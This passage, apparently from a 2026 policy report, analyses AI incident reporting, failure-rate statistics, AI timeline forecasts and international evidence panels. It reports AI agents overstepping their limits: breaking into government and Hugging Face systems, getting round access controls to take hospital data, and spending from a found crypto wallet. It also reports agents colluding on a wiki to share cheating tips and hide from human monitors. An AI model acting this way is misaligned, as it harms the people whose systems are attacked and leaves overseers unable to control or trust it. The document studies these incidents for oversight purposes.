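OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But the flaw remained for almost three months, and anyone else who found it could have used it. The delay also kept important information from officials who were judging the danger. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, published advice about the Hugging Face breach on 24 July, the government did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its own systems five weeks earlier. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the Australian breach unacceptable and complained to OpenAI about the delay, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. Three other government systems may also have been compromised.

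A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. An Australian 15-day rule that ran from discovery would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, or the nine days the news took to move through the Australian government. Faster warning would also have required closer monitoring by the developer and a government contact who acted on such reports at once.

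Detection can be much faster. In AISI tests that began on 25 July, agents also attacked outside systems. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the activity within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August. But AISI was watching a single evaluation, while OpenAI had to search the records of billions of runs.

### What voluntary disclosure leaves out

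On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models and a framework for disclosing such cases. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight, and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

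In one case, which OpenAI rated critical, an agent got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online. Both agents' written reasoning included questions about whether the action was permitted or ethical, but they went ahead. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct, and such grading can encourage the same behaviour in future.

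Outsiders probably know about most of these cases only because the developer published them, but the developer decides which cases to publish and when. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents spent about two months using a little-visited German wiki to exchange tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events.

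Voluntary disclosure also leaves out whatever the developer has not found. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, and OpenAI discovered many of them months later. OpenAI's agents may have behaved worse in May and June, or the company may have searched those months more thoroughly. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because a company that searches hard and publishes everything will look worse than one that does neither. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests.

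US law fills few of these gaps. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that US transparency laws would not cover events like these. Under California's SB 53, for example, a loss of control is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although the law also covers some forms of deception that increase catastrophic risk. The European Commission received a report on the wiki incident but would not say when. A regulator can learn about an incident this way without the public or other governments learning anything.

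### The missing denominator

To turn a count of failures into a rate, officials need to know how many times a failure could have happened, which OpenAI's list doesn't show. Dividing the 19 cases by the billions of runs that OpenAI reviewed would give a rate below one in 100 million, but this figure would mean very little because the 19 are only the cases that OpenAI found and chose to publish, a single case may involve hundreds of agents, and many runs may have given an agent no opportunity to break into anything.

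In AISI's July tests, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs (8%), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the other 79. Officials can use these figures to compare models, but not to estimate how often customers will see this behaviour, because the test conditions were much more permissive than ordinary use.

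The number of runs also matters when none has failed. If a model fails at rate *p* and runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, it is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A thousand runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of about three per 1,000. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, that rate would produce about 3,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure.

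AI deployments break the assumption of independence. Copies of a model share the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail. If a test repeats each of 50 situations 20 times, and all the repeats of a situation succeed or fail together, the 1,000 runs provide only 50 independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 6%. Attackers also search for inputs that cause failures, so failures may be far more common under attack than in a random sample.

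Agents can also influence one another. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery led hundreds of others to join the attack, so officials shouldn't count the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as 700 separate failures. A thousand clean runs by properly isolated agents would also have given little warning of how the same model would behave once its copies could communicate. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view.

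### Reporting in aviation and cybersecurity

The UN panel suggests adapting practices from industries that already manage high-risk systems, including aviation and cybersecurity. Their reporting schemes differ in what people report, who receives it and how the law protects them:

| Scheme | What people report | Who receives it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US air accident investigation | Accidents and certain serious incidents, immediately | The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates but cannot punish | Courts cannot use the board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits |
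| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Near misses and unsafe conditions, voluntarily | NASA, which does not regulate airlines | NASA removes names, and the regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days |
| EU cyber incident reporting | Significant incidents at important organisations, with a first warning within 24 hours | A national authority or response team | Reporting does not in itself increase liability |
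| Coordinated disclosure of software flaws | Flaws that someone finds in another organisation's software | The software's maker | Finders usually withhold details until the maker has had time to fix the flaw |

NASA warns against using its voluntary aviation safety reports to estimate how common a problem is, because pilots choose what to report. Officials instead calculate accident rates from mandatory accident reports and records of how much airlines fly. AI developers could supply similar totals for AI use, such as the number of agent runs for each model, broken down by whether the agents had internet access and which safeguards were on.

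Accident investigators also have a legal right to examine the evidence, whereas METR had access only because OpenAI invited it. Nolan reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared METR's visit to a crash investigation in which the wreckage was gone and the investigators had only days. The comparison is partly unfair, because METR estimated that it had records of over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But METR could not query the main model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it after the attack.

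Coordinated disclosure suits a flaw that nobody has yet exploited. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) already set rules for reporting flaws that the company finds in other organisations' software. Its email to Services Australia resembled such a report, describing a "security vulnerability" and offering a briefing. But OpenAI's agent had already exploited the flaw, so Australia needed an incident report sent to someone who would act on it immediately. Under rules like aviation's, the OpenAI staff who saw the message board in May could have reported it confidentially to an outside body. The company would also have had to report both break-ins as soon as it discovered them.

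## Forecasts and expert judgement about future systems

Test results and incident records describe systems that already exist, but California's registry of AI auditors, due by 1 January 2029, will deal with systems that nobody has built yet. The legislators who chose that date therefore relied on some view of how fast AI will improve, whether or not they wrote it down. Forecasters try to make such views explicit. In late 2026, prominent forecasts of when very capable AI would arrive ranged from 2027 to around 2050, partly because the forecasters had answered different questions.

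### Four ways to produce a forecast

The simplest method is to extend a measured trend. A forecaster picks a quantity, estimates how fast it has grown, and assumes it will keep growing at the same rate. If the quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. To predict when something important will happen, the forecaster also has to choose the value at which it happens.

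Expert surveys put the same questions to many specialists and report the median answer, which can depend heavily on the wording. In autumn 2023, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI polled 2,778 AI researchers. Those asked when machines would outperform people at every task gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked when machines could take over every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116, even though an occupation is only a collection of tasks.

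Judgemental forecasting gives people more time and measures their accuracy. Organisers recruit experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on questions such as elections and wars. In one 2022 tournament, 169 forecasters deliberated in four stages over four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Organisers usually report the group's median and score each forecast once the answer is known. A common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

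A median forecast can hide both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each accounted for about half of the variation in experts' forecasts.

Scenario writers describe one possible future in detail. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* period by period through to the end, then discarded that draft and started again. They drew their numbers from trends, war games and experts' comments, and later added a second, more hopeful ending. A scenario can show how developments affect one another, such as how AI that writes software might speed up AI research. But each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%.

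The title also misled some readers. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median dates were later. Both can be true if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many later years.

### How a small disagreement grows

In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel reported that the complexity of tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Over 24 months, complexity would grow 64-fold if it doubled every four months, but only about 11-fold if it doubled every seven.

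In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's Mythos succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take experts about three hours. If this 80% time horizon grew at the faster rate, AI would handle tasks of about 200 hours, or five working weeks, two years later, compared with about 33 hours, or less than one working week, at the slower rate.

The disagreement about dates grows too. AI would reach tasks that take a full working year (2,000 hours) in about three years at the faster rate and almost five and a half years at the slower one. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, even a trend that began with a seven-month doubling would reach them in under four years.

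Forecasters also disagree about which value matters. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, once used time horizons to predict when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this method's weaknesses huge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It is unclear what time horizon would correspond to that milestone, or whether any would, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend will accelerate. The three forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, though this depends on the companies' own accounts.

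Changes to such inputs affect forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project cut its assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### The spread at the end of 2026

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

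Lifland and his co-authors relied mainly on METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. METR estimated that a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors therefore estimated that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

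That figure depends on a guess, and METR's claim that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration rests on evidence it removed from the public version. The revision was also abrupt, since less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The group's new extrapolations range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so they are not independent confirmations.

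Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

The most distant dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered in the spring. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panel members forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The question defined AGI by its skill, price and availability.

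| Forecaster | Milestone | Answered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | November 2026 | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Sentinel, reported by Croxton | Superhuman AI | By November 2026 | About 2028 |
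| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% or more of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | April–May 2026 | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |

The 2050 date is easy to misread because it excludes the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. When that chance is included, the experts' median answers together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and about 20% by 2039.

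Definitions explain much of the gap between the first and last rows, since AI could automate AI research long before it could affordably do the work of lawyers and accountants. But they don't explain the gap between the second and last rows. Beating top experts is harder than beating 90th-percentile professionals, yet Lifland and his co-authors give it a higher probability before 2028 than the panel's experts give their milestone by 2039. The panel's conditions on price and availability might delay its milestone by some years, but probably not by decades.

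The date of polling probably explains a few more years of the difference. The panel answered about six months before METR's report and before the summer's advances in mathematics. Sentinel moved its date by three years. If the panel's experts moved theirs as far, their median would still be 2047.

Most of the remaining disagreement probably comes from assumptions about what happens after AI can do AI research. Lifland and his co-authors expect automated researchers to improve AI very quickly, and they set aside the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. The panel's question didn't exclude a slowdown, so panel members could allow for regulation, wars or chip shortages. An official can't settle this disagreement by averaging 2027 and 2050, because the two dates refer to different milestones and rest on different assumptions.

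### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most resolved forecasts about AI's abilities since 2022 have underestimated the pace of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts, including some of Todd's own, with about 18 months of progress. The table combines his examples with results from the Forecasting Research Institute, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

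| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6%) | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
| December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | Apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October | Too slow |
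| Todd, August 2025: 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 | Too slow |
| Median forecast: 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2025 | 81% | Slightly too fast |
| *AI 2027*: the pace of measurable progress | About 65% of the predicted pace during 2025, later revised to 75% | Too fast |

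Under the Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting tournaments where lower is better, a 2.3% forecast for an event that happened scores 0.95, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. One such miss proves little, because anyone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 events should expect about one to happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are better evidence of bias.

Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how scores grow. When a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a model can seem stuck for a year and then improve suddenly. Epoch AI found that respondents forecasting scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, made a different mistake by expecting companies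 to avoid publishing high scores.

The forecasters who expected too much were mostly company leaders. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Even *AI 2027* underestimated the pace on some measures. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

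A good forecasting record may not last. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast the next several years of AI progress remarkably well, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. When researchers repeated the survey in 2022, respondents said some milestones were years away when AI had already reached them or was about to, which suggests that luck had helped the first group.

Officials therefore have reason to expect AI to reach given test scores and narrow skills somewhat sooner than median forecasts predict, but less reason to make the panel's 2050 date earlier by the same proportion. Many of the misses share one cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now, and the panel's definition of AGI depends on AI being able to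 do ordinary jobs, not just tests.

### Whether to rely on untested models

A precise date from a computer model is no more certain than the assumptions behind it. Critics of the AI Futures Project's models object that nobody has tested the most important assumptions, such as how quickly AI's research skill will improve once AI does much of the research. Lifland and his co-authors got the February 2027 date, for example, by keeping only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, a figure based partly on a guess by METR. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

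Supporters reply that anyone who plans without an explicit forecast is silently assuming one. California's legislators passed the auditor registry about 28 months before its 2029 deadline. At the UN panel's two rates, the complexity of tasks that AI can do would grow 16-fold or 128-fold in that period, and the deadline suits the slower rate better. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in Fortune (2025) that AGI would be important enough to plan for now even if company leaders are too optimistic about when it will arrive.

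The reply shows that officials should write their assumptions down, but it doesn't make any particular forecasting model reliable. It is also weaker for policies worth adopting at any pace of progress, such as repairing hospital software. An official who wants to delay an AI model's release because of a forecast depends much more on the forecast being right.

### Forecasts that officials can use

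A forecast that nobody can score later is of little use to a government. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but does not define AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The report graded its ten predictions from the year before as two right, five partly right and three wrong, but this one will be hard to grade. A usable forecast needs a milestone that people can recognise, a date and a probability.

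A forecast also needs a range. In an earlier forecast, five members of Sentinel gave medians of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. Reporting only the middle value, 2031, would hide a 20-year disagreement. Officials responsible for emergencies may care most about the early end of the range, since they have to be ready before the median date.

Conditional forecasts have explicit assumptions, such as the assumption by Lifland and his co-authors that there would be no deliberate slowdown. Officials can also ask forecasters for two probabilities of an outcome, one if the government adopts a policy and one if it doesn't. The difference is an estimate of the policy's effect, although publishing a forecast can itself change what people do.

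Early indicators can help officials judge which forecast is coming true. Starting from three hours in May 2026, METR's 80% time horizon would reach about 12 hours by January 2027 if it doubled every four months, but about seven hours if it doubled every seven months. A single reading would not be enough to distinguish between these rates, because the measurements are imprecise and METR is running short of tasks hard enough for the best models. Officials could also track another indicator, such as the share of research tasks that agents complete unaided, and decide in advance which readings would lead them to revise a plan.

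They can also test a plan against several scenarios, as in robust decision making. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback. By this standard, the 2029 registry comes too late, and an emergency rule that expires at the end of 2027 lacks a fallback. The state could improve them by letting the agency open the registry early if an indicator passed an agreed level, and by making the emergency rule renewable.

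Summaries can undo all this care. Good Judgment (2026), in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, complained that the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a survey made superforecasters sound more confident than the full report did that AI would soon beat them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that dispute, but the same thing can happen whenever someone condenses a forecast for a minister. Here are two sentences that an adviser could write from the AI Futures Project's November forecast:

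- Bad: Experts now expect superintelligence in 2027.
- Good: On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that favours a pause, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, but three months earlier its own model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up behind this forecast.

The bad sentence attributes one group's forecast to "experts", replaces a defined milestone with a vaguer and larger one, and omits the probability and the condition. The good one is longer, but the minister can learn from it whose judgement this is and how recently it changed. If 2027 ends with no deliberate slowdown and no system that meets the milestone, the minister can count the forecast as a miss, whereas whoever wrote the bad sentence could still argue about what "superintelligence" meant.

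## Expert panels that summarise the evidence for governments

Ministers seldom have time to read laboratory trials, incident records and forecasts, so they often rely on experts to summarise them, a task called evidence synthesis. Two international panels do this for frontier AI, one that writes the *International AI Safety Report* and one within the United Nations. In October 2026 the White House asked its own science advisers for a separate assessment. People often compare such panels to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but AI changes much faster than the climate.

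### From studies to a summary

A panel first decides which questions to cover and which studies to trust. The IPCC relies mainly on peer-reviewed papers. AI panels can't, because researchers often publish without waiting for peer review, and much of the evidence about a model comes from the company that sells it. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* therefore accepted unreviewed work that showed signs of quality, such as clear methods, stated limitations and fair answers to objections. The report marks references from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can see when a claim about a product comes from its developer.

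The panel then grades the evidence. IPCC authors rate how much evidence supports a finding and how well the studies agree, and combine these into a level of confidence. Where they can, they add a probability in fixed terms, so that "likely" means at least a 66% chance and "very likely" at least 90%. The AI panels have no such scale and describe evidence in ordinary words such as "robust" or "thin", which readers may interpret differently.

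Conflicting studies are harder to summarise. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites US research that found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats the contrast as evidence that national institutions change AI's effect on jobs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) instead found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers. Their summary is consistent with both results without reference to institutions, because the US figure covers one age group and the Danish data cover workers more generally. A government might study Danish labour law if it accepted the UN panel's reading, or spend money on young workers if it accepted the other.

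Outside reviewers then comment on the draft. The IPCC's 2021 report on climate science drew more than 78,000 comments, and its authors had to answer each one. Finally, somebody has to settle the wording. Governments may water down findings they dislike if they settle it themselves, but they find it easier to ignore the result if the scientists do.

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Bengio names the IPCC as the report's inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the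 second on 3 February 2026. Short updates appeared in October and November 2025 because a year was too long to wait between full editions.

More than 30 people write the report and control its text. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an advisory panel, which gives "technical feedback only". Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also review drafts. The writers adopt comments where they think it appropriate, so no government or developer can veto a finding. The report contains no policy recommendations.

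Two things limit this independence. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works. The UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing a secretariat until the report has a long-term international home. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, had a representative on the first edition's advisory panel but is not listed on the 2026 panel. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a newsletter post, describes this absence as a refusal to back the report.

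For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. Their main findings were:

- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but still failed at some simple ones.
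- Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. In one competition an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.
- Testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them.
- Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary.
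- Progress until 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

The finding about testing has held up better than the one about programming. Only three months after publication, METR reported a three-hour result for Mythos, about six times the half-hour figure.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it approved the Secretary-General's list of 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from governments. No more than two members may share a nationality, and two Americans joined despite their government's vote.

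The panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report covers seven domains:

1. AI science and its likely direction
2. Uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. The economy
4. Security, systems and the environment
5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Culture, personal autonomy and child safety
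7. Management, governance and reliability

This breadth lets the panel include evidence that a report on frontier risks would leave out. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. The panel also names what it can't yet answer. For example, it found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument but little evidence of whether they work. It left out military uses because the General Assembly had excluded them.

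Three months left little time to check the United Nations report. Its summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but its chapter on the economy gives roughly 60%, compared with 1940 and for the United States only. The slip is minor and changes no conclusion, but a minister in another country who read only the summary would not know that the figure was American.

The panel's mandate also bars it from prescribing policy, but it sometimes comes close to doing so. It says "proactive investment is needed" in AI for neglected languages, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. It lists other venues too, as an honest broker would, but because it is part of the UN, it is not neutral on whether the UN should host the talks.

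The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its findings to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It expects its next annual report, a fuller assessment, to inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027.

### The US advisers' risk report

The US government voted against the UN panel and is seeking its own assessment. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, exists to implement the government's September accord with six AI developers (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026, the task force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The council is to evaluate three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's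 AI task force gets to work*).

The task force has 120 days for its own work, until about 12 February 2027, so the advisers presumably have to finish before then. They had published no findings by early December.

Unlike the two international panels, PCAST recommends policy as part of its job. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) says the council's purpose is to advise the president and recommend ways to strengthen American leadership in science and technology. That could make its report more useful to the officials who commissioned it, since they want to know what to do. It could also make the council reluctant to describe a risk whose obvious remedy would slow American companies. The first members President Trump appointed included Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose companies would bear part of the cost of any restriction.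 They know the industry well, but readers will need to see how the council handled their interests and whether outsiders reviewed the draft.

### Speed and approval compared with the IPCC

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | PCAST risk report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Yearly, with short updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs | A single report within months | Six to seven years per cycle |
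| Who chooses the experts | The chair and lead writers choose writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The president | Its elected scientific bureau, mostly from government nominations |
| Who settles the wording | The writers | The panel members | The council | Scientists for the full report; governments for the summary |
| Recommends policy | No | No | Yes | No |

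Governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line, and all of them have to accept it. Afterwards, they can't easily dispute findings that their own delegates agreed to. But this process causes delays, and some content is lost. In 2014, governments removed charts of emissions by countries' income level from a summary, although the charts stayed in the full report. The IPCC's approval sessions have become harder as climate policy has become more politicised, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

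Neither international AI panel needs governments to approve its wording, which is a large part of why both can publish every year. If the UN panel had adopted the IPCC's rule requiring government approval, the United States, which voted against the panel, could have blocked its summary. Under the present rule, the United States cannot block the report, but like any other government it can disregard the findings without going back on anything it approved.

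Speed also matters more for AI because the subject changes faster. The IPCC's 2021 report on climate science considered papers accepted by 31 January and came out on 9 August, 190 days later. Estimates of how much the planet has warmed change little in that time. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and released their report on 3 February 2026, a gap of 64 days.

The leading models changed even in that shorter gap. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and Google released Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December. Those were the only two general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in that period, excluding variants for programming. Including Mistral Large 3, from France, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from China, there were at least four releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two days after publication.

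Evidence goes further out of date between editions than in the gap before publication. At the UN panel's two doubling rates, the length of task that AI can do grows by about 23% to 44% during that 64-day gap. By the time a third edition is due in February 2027, the evidence in the second will be 14 months old, and that length would have grown four- to elevenfold. Over six years, the shortest IPCC cycle, it would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate.

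The UN panel's report also went out of date quickly. It describes Mythos as open only to a select group of organisations. That was accurate in April 2026, but public access to Fable 5, the version for general use, resumed on the day the report came out.

Both panels use shorter documents to keep up with events, including the UN panel's September brief on the Hugging Face breach. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Less scrutiny is easier to accept for an account of a single event than for a claim about AI's effect on whole economies, because the evidence for the broader claim is harder to weigh and delaying it by a few months does less harm.

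### Consensus and disagreement

A panel that publishes only what its members agree on may leave out what matters most. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded any future acceleration in ice flow into the sea, because scientists did not understand it well enough to agree on a figure. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues objected that the search for consensus had hidden the more dangerous possibilities from policymakers.

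The UN panel's members describe their report as a "broad consensus" and add that no member has to endorse every point. They don't say who disagreed, or about what. The panel has 40 members from many disciplines, so some may doubt a finding that others consider urgent.

Both panels report disagreement among researchers, though not among their own members. The UN panel gives economic forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output. It also cites a survey in which experts disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI would advance. Reporting this disagreement helps officials more than giving an average would. But a range of published forecasts doesn't show how many panel members find each end believable. The panel could poll its members anonymously on the main questions and publish the spread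 of answers, as forecasting organisations do.

The two panels are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of his senior advisers sit on the UN panel too. The UN panel also cites the report several times, including for its account of the evidence dilemma. When the two panels agree, a minister shouldn't treat the agreement as two separate confirmations.

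### Political balance and expertise

In his Council on Foreign Relations article, Tony Oweke sees a conflict between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Governments trust panels that represent them and respond to their concerns, while scientists need the freedom to report unwelcome evidence. Too much government involvement damages credibility, but a panel cut off from governments may produce findings that nobody uses. Oweke had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted closer links between governments and the panel. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

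Geographical balance may also reduce the panel's expertise. According to the United Nations report, American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, or 88%. Members from those two countries hold four of the panel's 40 seats.

Nationality is a poor guide to expertise, though. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, four members work mainly for large US technology companies, whatever their nationality. Oweke worries more about their independence than their expertise, especially since the resolution that created the panel did not specify how the panel should set its rules. In the IPCC, all member governments meet to decide the rules on conflicts of interest.

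The panel also needs more than knowledge of how to train a model, because specialists in frontier systems might never notice a dangerous translation into Tigrinya. But on a question such as whether agents can escape a developer's control, most of the 40 members have to rely on the few who study it, and readers can't tell from the report who those few were.

### What definitions leave out

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel took a political position when it defined AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives", but its 2023 revision removed "human-defined". The EU's AI Act also left out the phrase, but kept the idea that people design a system to operate with some autonomy. The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives.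 Salvaggio thinks this wording directs attention to what the machine does and away from the companies that built it, and that policies based on the report will repeat the omission.

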